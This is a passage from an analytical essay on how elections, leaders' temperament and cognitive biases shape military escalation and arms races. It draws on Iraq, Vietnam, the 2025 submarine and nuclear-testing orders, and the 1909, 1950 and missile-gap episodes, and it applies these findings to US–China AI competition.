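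They measured how fast each country's military spending grew as a share of its economy, allowing for conflicts, rivals' spending and the size of the armed forces. At first they found no effect of elections. When they separated NATO members from other countries, they found that military spending growth was 1.1 percentage points lower in NATO countries in the year before an election, and 1.4 points lower in the other countries in the election year itself. Social spending grew 0.7 points faster than usual in election years.

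The effect on military spending is small. A NATO country that would otherwise have spent 2% of GDP on its military spends about 1.98% in the year before an election. In the same estimates, a 10% rise in rivals' military spending goes with a rise of about 1.3% in a country's own, so an election lowers spending by roughly as much as an 8% increase by rivals raises it.

Testing different years for different groups of countries makes it easier to find a pattern by chance. Bove and colleagues suggested that NATO members cut earlier because their forces rely more on equipment, and equipment budgets take longer to change than payrolls. This is plausible, but they offered the explanation after the simpler test had failed. *General or Central Government?*, a working paper on wealthy democracies from 1995 to 2016, gives the finding some support, since it also reports somewhat lower defence spending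 in election years. Castro and Martins found that elections in 18 European countries between 1990 and 2012 mainly affected spending on public services, education, social protection and parts of health.

Bove and colleagues list several older studies of single countries, which have conflicting results. Nincic and Cusack reported in 1979 that American military spending rose during the two years before elections, but in 1986 Zuk and Woodbury found no electoral cycle in the United States. Dutch defence spending rose in election years. In Israel, military pay fell in the year before an election, while weapons purchases showed no such pattern.

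How threatened voters feel could explain some of this. When Bove and colleagues left out the six countries most often involved in conflicts, including the United States, the pre-election cut in the remaining NATO countries grew to 1.6 points. They concluded that governments have less to gain from cutting military spending when voters worry about security. Their data begin as the Cold War was ending. Earlier American voters had more reason to want weapons, and John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on a supposed Soviet lead in missiles. If voters come to see Chinese AI as a comparable danger, the Cold War may be a better guide than the 1990s.

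The totals also don't show what governments buy. A defence ministry could cut its overall budget before an election and still announce a large AI programme, and these studies would record only the cut.

### How elections change decisions in wartime

Statistics show when governments escalate but not what leaders were thinking. In *War on the Ballot* (2023), Payne used archives and interviews to study American presidents' decisions during the wars in Korea, Vietnam and Iraq. He compared what each president thought was best for the war with what they thought was safest for the next election, and looked for cases where the election changed the decision.

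If a president wants to escalate but fears the voters' reaction, he or she may delay the decision until after the election. A president who cannot wait may dampen the escalation by sending fewer troops or choosing a method that attracts less attention. In the opposite case, which Payne calls a spur, a president who would prefer restraint escalates because voters seem to want toughness. Payne uses the term hangover for cases where promises from the last campaign limit a president's choices. An approaching election can also weaken a president's position in negotiations. *War on the Ballot Review* reports that delay is the most common response in the book. In March 1964, President Lyndon Johnson told his national security adviser, "I've got to win an election", and put off the major decisions on Vietnam. He sent American forces into the war on a large scale in 1965.

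Payne's best-documented case is the "surge" of American troops into Iraq, which he describes in the Modern War Institute's *How Domestic Politics Affects Military Strategy*. By the spring of 2006 Iraq was sliding into civil war. President George W. Bush told his national security adviser that the strategy was not working and they needed a new one. Congressional elections were due in November, and in a June poll only 6% of Americans wanted more troops sent. Senior Republicans were asking Bush to bring some home.

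Several officials tried to start a reassessment during the following months. Individual agencies began their own reviews, but discussions with the president kept returning to minor adjustments. Bush later wrote that he had decided to wait until after the elections to announce any change of policy or personnel.

The Republicans lost the elections, and a formal review across the government began that same month. Bush repeatedly suggested sending more troops, and *War on the Ballot Review* says that he was willing to overrule nearly all of his national security team. In January 2007, he announced the surge of almost 30,000 troops. Payne estimates that electoral concerns had delayed it by at least six months.

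The election therefore delayed an escalation, but it did not improve the decision. It discouraged officials from reviewing a strategy that the president already thought was failing, and the eventual review lasted about two months. Bush gave a different reason for waiting, but it also makes the date of the election decisive. He wrote that he did not want Americans to think he was making national security decisions for political reasons.

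In *Article Review 146* (2020), Fordham reviewed *Presidents, Politics, and Military Strategy*, the article in which Payne first set out the Iraq cases. Fordham found Payne's account of the delay convincing but suggested that electoral pressure might also explain the surge itself. Bush could not run again, but he presumably cared about his party's prospects in 2008. A risky offensive that might succeed by then could have looked better than admitting defeat, which would make the surge a gamble for resurrection. If Fordham is right, the 2008 election encouraged the escalation that the previous election had delayed.

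Officials' recollections are also imperfect evidence. Lowy Institute's *When war planning politics collide* points out that the people Payne interviewed have legacies tied to the war. An official who opposed the old strategy has some reason to blame the election for its survival.

During the Vietnam War, elections discouraged American presidents from retreating. Trager quotes Henry Kissinger advising President Richard Nixon in 1971 to postpone the end of the war so that any bad results would come too late to affect the 1972 election. In August 1972 they discussed how to keep the South Vietnamese government from collapsing before the vote, although Nixon doubted that it would survive in the long run. Fordham describes an argument by Daniel Ellsberg, a former defence official, that presidents felt pressure both to avoid costly escalation and to avoid a communist victory before the next election.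 Ellsberg called the result a "stalemate machine", in which presidents escalated a little at a time to avoid losing, with little hope of winning.

Bush in 2006 and Nixon in 1972 both wanted to avoid bad news before an election, so Bush delayed sending troops and Nixon delayed a settlement. Elections thus push leaders away from whichever choice is likely to produce the more visible failure before the vote.

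The effect of elections may also depend on the president's party. Trager found that members of Congress have reason to act in line with their party's reputation, while presidents have reason to act against it. A Democratic president, whom voters may suspect of weakness, therefore has more to gain from fighting.

### Which kind of escalation does AI competition resemble?

The findings on war, budgets and recessions fit together fairly well if voters punish governments for losses they can see and reward toughness when they lose little by it. Large wars become rarer before elections, while the conflicts that follow recessions tend to be small. Voters also seem to notice losses most when the losses are local. Musgrave's *Iraq Casualties and GOP Vote Share* describes research by Kriner and Shen, which found that local casualties in Iraq hurt Republican candidates in the 2006 Senate elections but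 national casualties did not.

One weakness of this explanation is that leaders who could run again had fewer of the disputes that Conconi and colleagues counted, even though these include fairly minor actions such as threats and shows of force. But that result is for pairs of democracies, and voters may be unimpressed by a threat against another democracy. Toughness towards an unpopular autocracy could win more votes.

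None of these studies examined AI competition, so applying their findings to it is inference. Most AI escalation so far seems to be the kind that does voters little visible harm. Neither a speech about beating China nor a new export control puts soldiers at risk, and voters see no harm from dropping a safety test unless an accident happens before they vote. Elections therefore probably encourage these steps more than they restrain them. That includes congressional elections such as the one in November 2026, since Bush was not on the ballot in 2006 either.

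The results of Bove and colleagues suggest that a government would avoid a crash AI programme before a vote if the money came from pensions or health care. But private companies pay for much of American AI development, so a president can promise to win the race without cutting anything that voters value. Payne (2021), in *Bringing the boys back home*, argued that campaign promises constrained later decisions in Vietnam and Iraq, and a president who had promised to win the AI race might find it similarly awkward to accept limits on it after the election.

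A measure that does little harm at home can do much more if the rival retaliates, as China did in 2025 by restricting rare earth exports. A shortage that closed factories during a campaign would give a president a strong electoral reason to settle.

Sabotage is more worrying, because dampening could make it more likely. Payne notes that special forces, drones and cyber technology usually carry less electoral risk than large troop deployments, and he gives the example of covert sabotage instead of bombing. A president who thought an open confrontation over AI too dangerous before an election might approve a secret cyberattack on a Chinese data centre. American voters might never hear of it, but the Chinese government could discover it and treat it as an attack.

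A preventive attack on a rival's AI programme would more closely resemble the wars that Gaubatz counted. A president would have good reason to put it off until after the vote, and the delay might give officials time to find out whether the threat was real. But the surge shows that a president can return to a postponed escalation within days of an election, with more freedom to act than before. Payne's theory also allows for delay only when a decision can wait, and a president who believed that China was weeks from a decisive breakthrough might feel unable to wait.

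## Does a leader's temperament change what a government does?

Two presidents facing the same rival and the same election calendar may still decide differently because one enjoys risk and the other avoids it. Studies have found that American presidents who sought excitement, or had a very high opinion of themselves, were more willing to use force. The samples are small, though, and most of the personality scores come from historians who already knew which presidents had gone to war.

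### Measuring personality from a distance

Leaders rarely take personality tests for researchers, so researchers ask other people about them. The psychologists Steven Rubenzer and Thomas Faschingbauer had biographers and other specialists answer more than 200 questions about the president each had studied. The questionnaire measures the "Big Five" traits (neuroticism, extraversion, openness, agreeableness and conscientiousness) and narrower traits within them, such as excitement-seeking. People's answers about an acquaintance closely match the acquaintance's own answers. Ratings may be less accurate for a president like William McKinley, whom no living biographer has met.

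Researchers have also scored presidents' speeches for how much they focus on power, achievement and friendship. Presidents who scored high on power entered more wars and made fewer peace agreements. Coders can score a speech without knowing who gave it or what happened next. But speechwriters draft much of the text, and a president who expects a war has good reason to talk about power whatever his temperament.

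A third kind of evidence is biographical facts, such as whether a leader served in the armed forces. A service record stays the same however the leader's decisions turn out, but it is only indirect evidence of self-control or appetite for risk.

Hindsight distorts expert ratings the most. A historian who knows that Lyndon Johnson sent half a million troops to Vietnam may rate him as more domineering than a colleague would have in 1962, knowing only his Senate career. If a study then uses that rating to explain Johnson's wars, its reasoning is partly circular, because the wars influenced the rating. A study could limit raters to letters and records from before the presidency, but specialists would still know what happened later.

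### What the studies found

*Presidential Personality* (Gallagher and Allen, 2014) compared the Big Five ratings of American presidents with their decisions about military force. Presidents who scored high on excitement-seeking were more likely to use force to carry out their foreign policy. The paper also examined how consistent presidents were, which matters because a rival can prepare for a reliable hawk more easily than for a leader whose choices vary widely. Gallagher's earlier dissertation, *Who Ups the Ante?*, found mixed results for particular risk-related traits, although leaders' appetite for risk seemed to matter overall. The mixed results are a reason not to put much weight on any single trait, since a researcher who tests several will sometimes find a link by chance.

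Harden (2021) studied narcissism in the 19 U.S. presidents who served between 1897 and 2008. The narcissism score combined high assertiveness and excitement-seeking with low modesty, compliance and straightforwardness. More narcissistic presidents were more likely to start disputes with other great powers without help from allies. An earlier version, *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2020), explains why. Most leaders who want to divert attention choose a battle they can win easily, but narcissistic leaders prefer to face a high-status opponent alone because that does more for their self-image.

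A president's choice of rival helps to separate temperament from electoral calculation. Hess and Orphanides expected a president seeking re-election to choose a small conflict. A president who picks a quarrel with the strongest available rival, which in AI is China, looks more like Harden's narcissist if a weaker rival would impress voters just as well.

Harden also found that more narcissistic presidents kept wars going longer, and compared Dwight Eisenhower, who reached an armistice in Korea within months of taking office, with Richard Nixon, who took four years to reach a settlement in Vietnam.

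These results are weaker than they may appear. A president's score is the same throughout his time in office, so each additional year of Johnson's presidency adds little evidence about the effect of temperament. With 19 presidents, two or three unusual ones could produce the whole pattern. Gallagher and Allen's study does not independently confirm Harden's, because both use the same expert ratings, and both results depend partly on the ratings for excitement-seeking.

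Research on the general public supports the link between narcissism and aggression. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Trump's narcissistic tendencies raise alarm about the war in Iran* (2026) cites a 2021 analysis of 437 studies that found narcissism was consistently associated with aggression, including bullying and online trolling. But unlike someone posting an insult online, a president who wants to attack another country needs thousands of people to carry out the order.

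In *Why Leaders Fight*, Horowitz, Stam and Ellis (2015) used the backgrounds of more than 2,000 leaders from around the world rather than expert ratings. Leaders who had served in the armed forces without seeing combat were especially likely to start militarised disputes, as were former rebels. The sample is much larger, and hindsight affects backgrounds less than ratings. But it is hard to know what the backgrounds measure, because someone who joins a rebellion probably liked risk beforehand, and countries that put former rebels in charge tend to have violent politics under any leader.

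Yarhi-Milo (2018), in *Who Fights for Reputation*, studied leaders who are "high self-monitors", psychologists' term for people who readily adjust their behaviour to impress others. Yarhi-Milo had historians rate presidents on this trait, ran survey experiments with members of the public, and used archives to examine crises under Jimmy Carter, Ronald Reagan and Bill Clinton. High self-monitors took part in more militarised disputes and started more of them. Carter, a low self-monitor, refused in 1978 when his national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, wanted to send an aircraft carrier towards the Horn of Africa to show resolve against the Soviet Union.

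Caring about one's image is different from being impulsive. A leader who cares a lot about their image, called a high self-monitor, may spend weeks planning how to look tough, and a mandatory delay would not prevent that. Such a leader should also be more vulnerable to audience costs, since backing down in public would hurt them personally as well as politically.

### Biases that favour hawkish advice

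Even a calm and modest leader has ordinary human biases in judgement. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon argued that these biases mostly favour hawks. *Hawkish Biases and the Interdisciplinary Study of Conflict Decision-Making* (Renshon and Kahneman, 2017) defines "hawkish" as a tendency towards suspicion, hostility and aggression during a conflict, and towards less trust when settling it. Their earlier article "Why Hawks Win", quoted in American Heritage's *Optimism in War*, said that the biases lead leaders to exaggerate an adversary's evil intentions, misjudge how the adversary sees them, expect too much when fighting starts, and concede too little in negotiations.

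Econlib (2015) describes a war-game experiment on overconfidence. Participants first ranked themselves against the other players, then played six rounds, choosing in each among options that included negotiating, surrendering and fighting. They were too optimistic on average, and the most optimistic were the most likely to attack. In Harvard Magazine's *Willing to War*, Renshon explains that people become overconfident because they exaggerate their strengths, overestimate how much they control events and form unrealistic views of the likely outcome.

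Another bias is a willingness to gamble to avoid a certain loss. In one of Kahneman and Renshon's examples, people choose between losing $890 for certain and a gamble with a 90% chance of losing $1,000 and a 10% chance of losing nothing. The gamble loses $900 on average, which is slightly worse, but most people take it. A leader who sees a rival's lead in AI as a certain loss may gamble on a crash programme for the same reason. This resembles gambling for resurrection, but even a leader whose job is secure could make this mistake.

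The economist Robin Hanson, in *Disagreement Case Study*, replied that the hawkish bias looks too systematic and useful to be an accident, and that people more likely evolved it because it served them. Kahneman and Renshon answered that Hanson was assuming that thinking suited to prehistoric times was still perfect in an age of world wars. Hanson objected that his reply had explicitly said otherwise.

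Hanson's argument is a plausible account of where the bias came from, but it gives little reason to think hawkish advice is safer. Suspicion may help one side in a bargain but leave both worse off when both are suspicious, as in the security dilemma. Kahneman and Renshon's case has a larger gap, because they establish the biases mainly in ordinary people and infer their effect on governments. Some errors also favour doves, such as wishful thinking about a rival's promises, and laboratory experiments cannot show which errors have more influence in a cabinet meeting. There is no dependable cure either, since Renshon told Harvard Magazine that attempts to train people out of their biases had worked only intermittently.

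### Does it help to seem unstable?

A leader with a reputation for rashness might frighten rivals into giving way. Nixon called this the "madman theory" and tried it in October 1969. He wanted the Soviet Union to press North Vietnam into a settlement. He had just dropped plans for a major offensive against North Vietnam, and instead raised the readiness of American nuclear forces for about two and a half weeks. Late in the month, B-52 bombers carrying nuclear weapons flew patrols in the far north. The administration kept the alert secret from the American public but meant Soviet intelligence to notice it. Senior commanders carried out the orders without learning their purpose.

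The alert did not produce the settlement Nixon wanted. According to a commentary from Tufts University, first-hand and scholarly accounts agree that his madman gambits won no concessions. An unexplained signal is also easy to misread. Soviet leaders were in a border conflict with China in the autumn of 1969 and could have thought the bombers were connected to it. Nixon planned the alert with a few advisers as an alternative to a bigger attack, so it was calculated escalation designed to look impulsive. It could still have gone wrong as an impulsive order can, because most of the officials who might have found problems with it did not know its purpose.

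One failure does not refute the theory, but McManus (2019), in *Crazy Like a Fox?*, was the first to test it on a large number of cases, using news reports to measure which leaders had a reputation for mental instability. Such a reputation made it harder to deter challenges in general. It also sometimes hurt leaders in crises, though it may have helped them under certain conditions. McManus later corrected a coding error in a measure of military capabilities used in all the main regressions, and most of the resulting changes did not affect the conclusions.

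McManus attributes the harm to a commitment problem. A rival may believe that a mad leader will carry out a threat but doubt that the leader will keep the peace in return for a concession, so the rival has little reason to concede. According to CEIBS's *Crazy Like a Fox?*, a summary of McManus's research, the problem is worst when the leader's reputation for madness is very strong. The strategy works better for leaders who seem extreme about a single issue, since a rival can satisfy them on that issue and expect to be left alone.

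News reports are an imperfect measure of a leader's temperament. Journalists may call a leader mad for repeatedly getting into conflicts, in which case the conflicts produce the reputation. Looking unstable is also different from being unstable. In January 2017, McManus warned in LSE's *Trump's foreign policy is unlikely to benefit from a Madman advantage* that genuine instability is likely to cause strategic mistakes, whatever the benefits of pretending.

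The commitment problem is probably the most important part of this research for AI. A limit on dangerous systems requires each side to believe that the other will still be complying next year. If Beijing thinks an American president might abandon the limit in a fit of temper, the president's frightening reputation makes agreement harder.

### The submarine order of August 2025

On 31 July 2025, the former Russian president Dmitry Medvedev reminded Trump on social media that Russia still had Soviet-era nuclear strike capabilities. The next day Trump posted that he had ordered two "Nuclear Submarines" to "the appropriate regions". Stewart, Landay and Jones reported for Reuters that US officials had earlier said they did not take Medvedev's comments as a serious threat. The Navy and the Pentagon would not say whether any submarine had moved. Trump's post did not specify where the submarines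 would go or what capabilities they had, according to Good Morning America's *Trump moves nuclear submarines in response to Russia's 'highly provocative' statement* (2025).

All American submarines run on nuclear power, but only 14 carry nuclear weapons. Mark Cancian and Chris Park concluded in *Trump Moves "Nuclear" Subs* that when Trump ordered "nuclear" submarines to move, he almost certainly meant attack submarines, which don't carry nuclear weapons. The missile submarines had no need to move, since they can hit Russia from anywhere in the Atlantic. Two days after the order, Trump said the submarines were in place. At normal speeds a submarine covers 600 to 1,200 miles in that time, so these must already have been at sea nearby. A commentator suggested to Fox News that Trump might simply have attached a message to a routine rotation.

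The speed of the post and the officials' lack of concern suggest impulse, but there is also a reasonable case that the move was calculated. Trump had given Russia until 8 August to agree to a ceasefire in Ukraine, and his envoy was about to visit Moscow. Cancian and Park thought he probably wanted to strengthen the envoy's negotiating position and push back against Russian nuclear threats, and judged the move about the least provocative available. Lavikainen (2025), in *US nuclear signalling towards Russia*, considered the move useful for deterring further threats. Both explanations could be true, because a leader can act in anger and still choose a fairly safe way to show it.

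By the end of September, Trump was describing the order more vaguely, telling a meeting of generals that he had moved "a submarine or two" to the coast of Russia (The Intercept, 2025). The public still does not know which submarines moved, if any did. Nuclear tension between the two countries has since grown for other reasons. New START, the treaty that limited their deployed warheads, expired in February 2026. In November, *Russia Prioritizing Nuclear Weapons Infrastructure as NATO Tensions Spike* (Lemon, 2026) reported that a senior Russian diplomat thought the world was "inching closer" to nuclear war.

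The post probably did little military harm, but it could make a later crisis harder to handle. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists told Reuters that Trump was creating a "commitment trap" by encouraging people to expect a nuclear response if tensions rose further. If Trump does nothing the next time a Russian official makes a threat, he may appear to be retreating.

### The nuclear testing order of October 2025

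On 30 October 2025, Trump posted from a helicopter on his way to meet Xi Jinping in South Korea that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. In the post, which the Hoover Institution reproduces, he also promised that the process would begin immediately. The United States had not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992. Russia had just announced tests of a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, but these tested delivery systems and involved no nuclear explosion, according to Deep Cuts' *Preserving the Test Moratorium* (2026).

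The order seems to have had little review. Trump gave it to the wrong department, because the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, would run any test. Nobody explained what kind of test the president wanted. According to Exchange Monitor, the agency would need six to ten months to prepare a simple explosion, or 24 to 36 months for a full underground one.

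Officials then narrowed the order. Three days after the post, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said that the tests would be "non-critical explosions", which involve no nuclear chain reaction (Arms Control Association, *Trump Says U.S. Will Resume Nuclear Testing*). CNN's *Department of Energy officials to meet with White House* reported that Wright, NNSA head Brandon Williams and officials from the weapons laboratories were planning to talk the president out of explosive testing. Williams had already told senators that he "would not advise" it, according to AIP. In March 2026 Admiral Richard Correll, the nominee to lead American nuclear forces, saw no need for warhead tests either (Navy Times, *Nominee to head US nuclear forces sees no need for warhead tests*, 2026).

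But Trump's testing order remained in effect. In February 2026 US officials publicly accused China of a secret nuclear test in June 2020 and said Trump had been referring to Russian and Chinese violations. In an internal memo that month, the NNSA told staff to carry out the president's testing directive before the end of 2028. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said the United States was ready to match the alleged Chinese tests (Tandon 2026, *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*). In August he was still defending preparations to resume testing (Salem 2026, *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization*).

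By the autumn of 2026, the United States had still not exploded a nuclear device. On 30 September the NNSA (2026) set off chemical explosives in a tunnel in Nevada to improve its ability to detect other countries' hidden tests. A week later, Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* that the administration was seeking visits by each country to the other's nuclear sites. Preparation time cannot fully explain the delay, because the ten months a simple test might need had passed by the end of August. The officials who doubted the order, or at least disagreed about its meaning, probably slowed it down.

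*Two Nuclear Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Kimball, 2026) calls the directive impulsive and attributes it to a wish for political retribution and a belief that another country had cheated. *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing* (Schneider, 2026) defends it as a response to Russian and Chinese testing. China denies that it conducted a nuclear test in 2020, and Kimball notes that the available seismic data do not show conclusively that the event was nuclear. Even a justified complaint would not explain why the order went to the wrong department without saying what to test, so the decision could have been impulsive even if the concern behind it was reasonable.

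The announcement also had effects abroad, despite the delay at home. Within a week, President Vladimir Putin told officials to draw up proposals for possible Russian nuclear tests.

### When temperament should matter most

Someone who thinks circumstances drive states' behaviour can accept most of this evidence and still doubt that temperament explains much. Parties and voters screen out many reckless candidates, and those who win inherit alliances, budgets and advisers that limit what they can do. Selection can also create a misleading correlation between hawkish leaders and conflict. In Jackson and Morelli's model, voters may pick a hawk to gain bargaining power, so an intense rivalry could produce both the hawkish leader and the conflict that follows. Horowitz, Stam and Ellis accept part of this argument, claiming that leaders matter within the limits set by domestic institutions and the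 international system.

Screening is not always a safeguard, however. Election campaigns reward confidence and skill at attracting attention, which are close to some of the traits that Harden measured. Advisers are supposed to restrain a president, but presidents choose many of their own, so a leader who dislikes objections can appoint people who won't raise them.

The testing order shows how strong constraints can limit a leader. A full nuclear test takes years to prepare, and the laboratories can use decades of data to argue that it is unnecessary. The relevant officials also knew about the order and could object. The submarine order faced fewer obstacles because the submarines were already at sea and the president could direct them without waiting for laboratories or Congress. Temperament should matter most when a leader has only minutes or days to decide, when the technology is too new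 for anyone to show that the leader is wrong, and when few officials have the knowledge or authority to object.

An order to put a new AI system into military service could meet all of these conditions. The armed forces might install the software within days, on computers they already have. Experts disagree about what advanced systems will do, so a president who wants to hurry can probably find a qualified person who says the system is safe. If the work is secret, as Nixon's alert was, the people best placed to object may not hear of the order until the military has carried it out.

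## What part did domestic politics play in earlier arms races?

Domestic politics mattered in four of the best-documented arms build-ups of the twentieth century: British battleships in 1909, the American hydrogen bomb in 1950, American long-range missiles around 1960, and American missile defence in 1967. It probably changed the outcome only in the last two, since leaders with nothing to fear from voters would likely have made much the same choice in 1909 and 1950. Each decision followed months of argument, so the four cases provide evidence about calculated escalation but little about leaders who act on impulse.

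### The dreadnought scare of 1909

In 1908 Britain's Liberal government ordered only two dreadnoughts, the newest and most powerful type of battleship. That autumn the Admiralty, which ran the Royal Navy, learned that Germany had promised contracts for two large warships months ahead of its published timetable. Seligmann traced the sources of this information in *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*. Captain Herbert Heath, the naval attaché in Berlin, reported the early contracts in October and, soon afterwards, that shipbuilders were collecting material. In February 1909 a shipyard in Danzig refused to let in Trevor Dawson, a senior manager at the arms company Vickers, so he walked out onto the ice in front of it and saw that work had begun on a battleship's keel.

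British officials had expected Germany to have 13 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912. They now thought it would have 17 and might have 21, while Britain would have 18.

The Unionist opposition gained most from the alarm and took up the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait". Arms makers gained too. H. H. Mulliner, who managed the Coventry Ordnance Works, had been telling the government since 1906 that Krupp, Germany's main gunmaker, was expanding. Naval officers were wary of him because his company would profit from a larger fleet, and one asked for confirmation from "an unprejudiced source". They trusted Dawson of Vickers, presumably because he was a former naval officer, although his company would profit just as much.

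Inside the government, the incentives mostly favoured restraint. David Lloyd George, the chancellor, and Winston Churchill led a group of ministers who wanted to hold down naval spending. The prime minister had put Reginald McKenna in charge of the navy because he expected McKenna to be sceptical of its requests. But the intelligence convinced McKenna that the navy needed more ships, and he risked his career by demanding them. The admirals on the Admiralty's board let it be known that they would resign together if ministers ignored their warning.

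After months of argument, the government ordered four dreadnoughts and promised four more if they proved necessary. In July it confirmed all eight, by then also citing Italian and Austro-Hungarian plans.

Germany had only ten dreadnoughts in the spring of 1912. The German navy minister, Alfred von Tirpitz, admitted in March 1909 that contracts for two ships had been awarded early, but neither ship entered service early. The British Admiralty had based its estimate of Germany's building speed on the size of its shipyards and gun factories. It missed two bottlenecks, a cumbersome procurement system and a monopoly supplier that delivered armour plate late.

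German domestic politics had helped create the rivalry. The Navy Law of 1900 doubled the planned battle fleet to 38 ships, and the German Navy League, a mass organisation with support from heavy industry, campaigned for more. In 1930 the historian Eckart Kehr argued that the fleet depended on a domestic bargain that gave industrialists warship orders and landowners tariffs on imported grain. When a new chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, tried to reach an agreement with Britain after the scare, Tirpitz opposed him.

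The early contracts themselves may have had a domestic motive. Heath's predecessor, Philip Dumas, later wrote that in August 1908 he had told the Admiralty that Germany was starting ships early to keep shipyard workers employed during a depression. His recollection would be weak evidence alone, but the head of the navy, Admiral John Fisher, gave McKenna almost the same explanation in a letter that same month. By the winter, officials were treating the early contracts as part of a secret bid for naval superiority.

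Seligmann's evidence makes it unlikely that the Admiralty exaggerated the threat to get money, as several historians have suspected. Naval intelligence repeated the claim about early contracts in an internal document in 1913, long after Parliament had voted the money, and a senior admiral expressed the same fears in a private letter to a colleague who did not need persuading. The officials made an honest error by assuming the worst about German intentions.

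At most part of this was suboptimal arming, meaning arming that fits the state's external situation badly. Britain depended on the sea for food, and its rival had a large fleet programme and a minister who had just done what he said he would not do. A politically secure prime minister with the same reports would almost certainly have ordered more than two ships. The choice of eight over four is harder to defend, and public clamour probably helped to settle it. Churchill later wrote, with hindsight, that he and Lloyd George had been right about the numbers but wrong in the larger sense, because war came in 1914. Given what ministers knew in 1909, ordering four ships with an option on four more was reasonable, but domestic politics made it harder to wait before using the option.

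### The hydrogen bomb decision of 1950

On 23 September 1949, President Harry Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. American scientists had discussed a far more powerful weapon, the hydrogen bomb or "Super", for years. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that built American nuclear weapons, told Truman that one bomb might devastate 100 square miles or more, according to the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*. Nobody yet knew how to make one, and American officials did not know whether the Soviet Union was trying.

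The Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), met for two days at the end of October under the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Six of the eight members present wanted the United States to commit never to build it. The other two, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, wrote that the weapon's practical effect was "almost one of genocide" (quoted by the Nuclear Museum). They proposed inviting other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought the United States could probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge, and could retaliate with the atomic bombs it already had.

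Congress, the armed forces and a few scientists pressed Truman to build the hydrogen bomb. History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb* describes how Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the joint congressional committee on atomic energy, and the physicist Edward Teller pushed for a crash programme. Truman complained of "being blitzed into the thing by the military establishment". His opponents were already blaming him for the communist victory in China that autumn, and a decision to forgo the bomb would have given them another reason to attack him. Press reports in January made the secret debate public and made it harder for him to delay.

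Truman met his three senior advisers for about seven minutes on 31 January 1950. David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, began to explain his doubts. Truman asked whether the Russians could build the weapon, heard that they could, and approved the programme.

Truman's decision on the hydrogen bomb was more deliberate than it looks. Officials had studied the question for nearly four months, and Truman seems to have had little doubt about the answer before the meeting began, so another hour of discussion would probably have changed nothing. His initial order was narrower than the public believed. In his letter to Lilienthal of 31 January 1950, he told the Atomic Energy Commission to find out whether the weapon was technically feasible, and left the scale and pace for the commission and the Defense Department to settle. The New York Times headline the next morning said he had ordered the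 bomb built. In early March he signed a secret order for an all-out effort, according to The New York Review of Books.

The United States exploded its first full-scale hydrogen device in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a weapon that partly used fusion in 1953 and its first true hydrogen bomb in November 1955.

Historians who think the external threat was enough to explain Truman's decision to develop the hydrogen bomb have a strong case. The Soviet atomic test came earlier than most American officials expected. Defense & Aerospace Report's *President Truman Directs US to Develop Hydrogen Bomb* (2017) also points to the unmasking of Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the American bomb programme who had spied for Moscow. Later evidence strengthened the case by showing that Soviet physicists had been working on a hydrogen bomb since 1948, before Truman's decision. One of them, Andrei Sakharov,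 later wrote that Soviet leaders would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness.

A secure president with the same information would therefore probably have approved at least the research. The decision is harder to defend on diplomacy, because the United States never tried Fermi and Rabi's proposal to invite Moscow to join a pledge not to develop the weapon. Sakharov's account suggests that the proposal would have failed, but asking would have done little harm. Domestic pressure may have helped rule it out, since a president who paused to negotiate would have looked slow. The record does not show that Truman would otherwise have tried it, so the hydrogen bomb is a poor example of suboptimal arming and only a possible example of a missed chance to avoid a more dangerous race.

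### The missile gap, 1957–61

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced the first successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket able to carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. On 4 October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans concluded that the Soviet Union would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States, and they called this supposed lead the "missile gap".

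A month after Sputnik, a committee that Eisenhower had set up under the lawyer Rowan Gaither delivered a secret report. It warned that Soviet missiles could make American bombers vulnerable by 1959 and recommended about $44 billion of extra spending over five years, more than half of it on fallout shelters. Its conclusions leaked to the Washington Post before the end of the year.

American intelligence knew very little. Parkinson and Potter (2011), in *Closing the Missile Gap*, a history written inside the CIA and later declassified, describe how analysts worked from missile tests, Soviet boasts and guesses about factory capacity. They had not found a single operational launch site. An estimate issued in February 1960 gave these numbers of Soviet ICBM launchers, which later analysis made it possible to compare with the real ones:

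| Middle of | Intelligence agencies' projection | Air Force projection | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 35 | 35 | 4 |
| 1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 4 |
| 1962 | 250–350 | 385 | 38 |
| 1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 91 |

Some evidence suggested that these figures were too high. By the summer of 1959 the Soviet Union had carried out only 25 ICBM tests. A panel of outside experts had expected 30 to 40, and it concluded that the programme was not a crash effort. The CIA analyst Roland Inlow calculated that building the estimated force might take as many as 500,000 construction workers, but nobody could find signs of them. Officials checked about 95 suspected launch locations and could confirm only the test range.

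The Air Force, which would operate most American missiles, gave the highest estimates of Soviet missile strength and publicly challenged the president's defence policy. Senators such as Stuart Symington, Lyndon Johnson and John F. Kennedy supported the Air Force, and all three sought the Democratic presidential nomination in 1960. Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, note that the worst exaggerations came from the Air Force, which stood to benefit, and that the administration's opponents used leaked intelligence against it.

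The Army and Navy produced the lowest estimates of the Soviet missile force, which were closest to the truth but still too high. Both services had an interest in low estimates. A smaller Soviet force weakened the case for giving the Air Force more of the defence budget, and the Navy had its own missile submarines to pay for. Parkinson and Potter count 36 dissenting footnotes in the August 1960 estimate and say the footnotes served the short-term interests of the services that wrote them.

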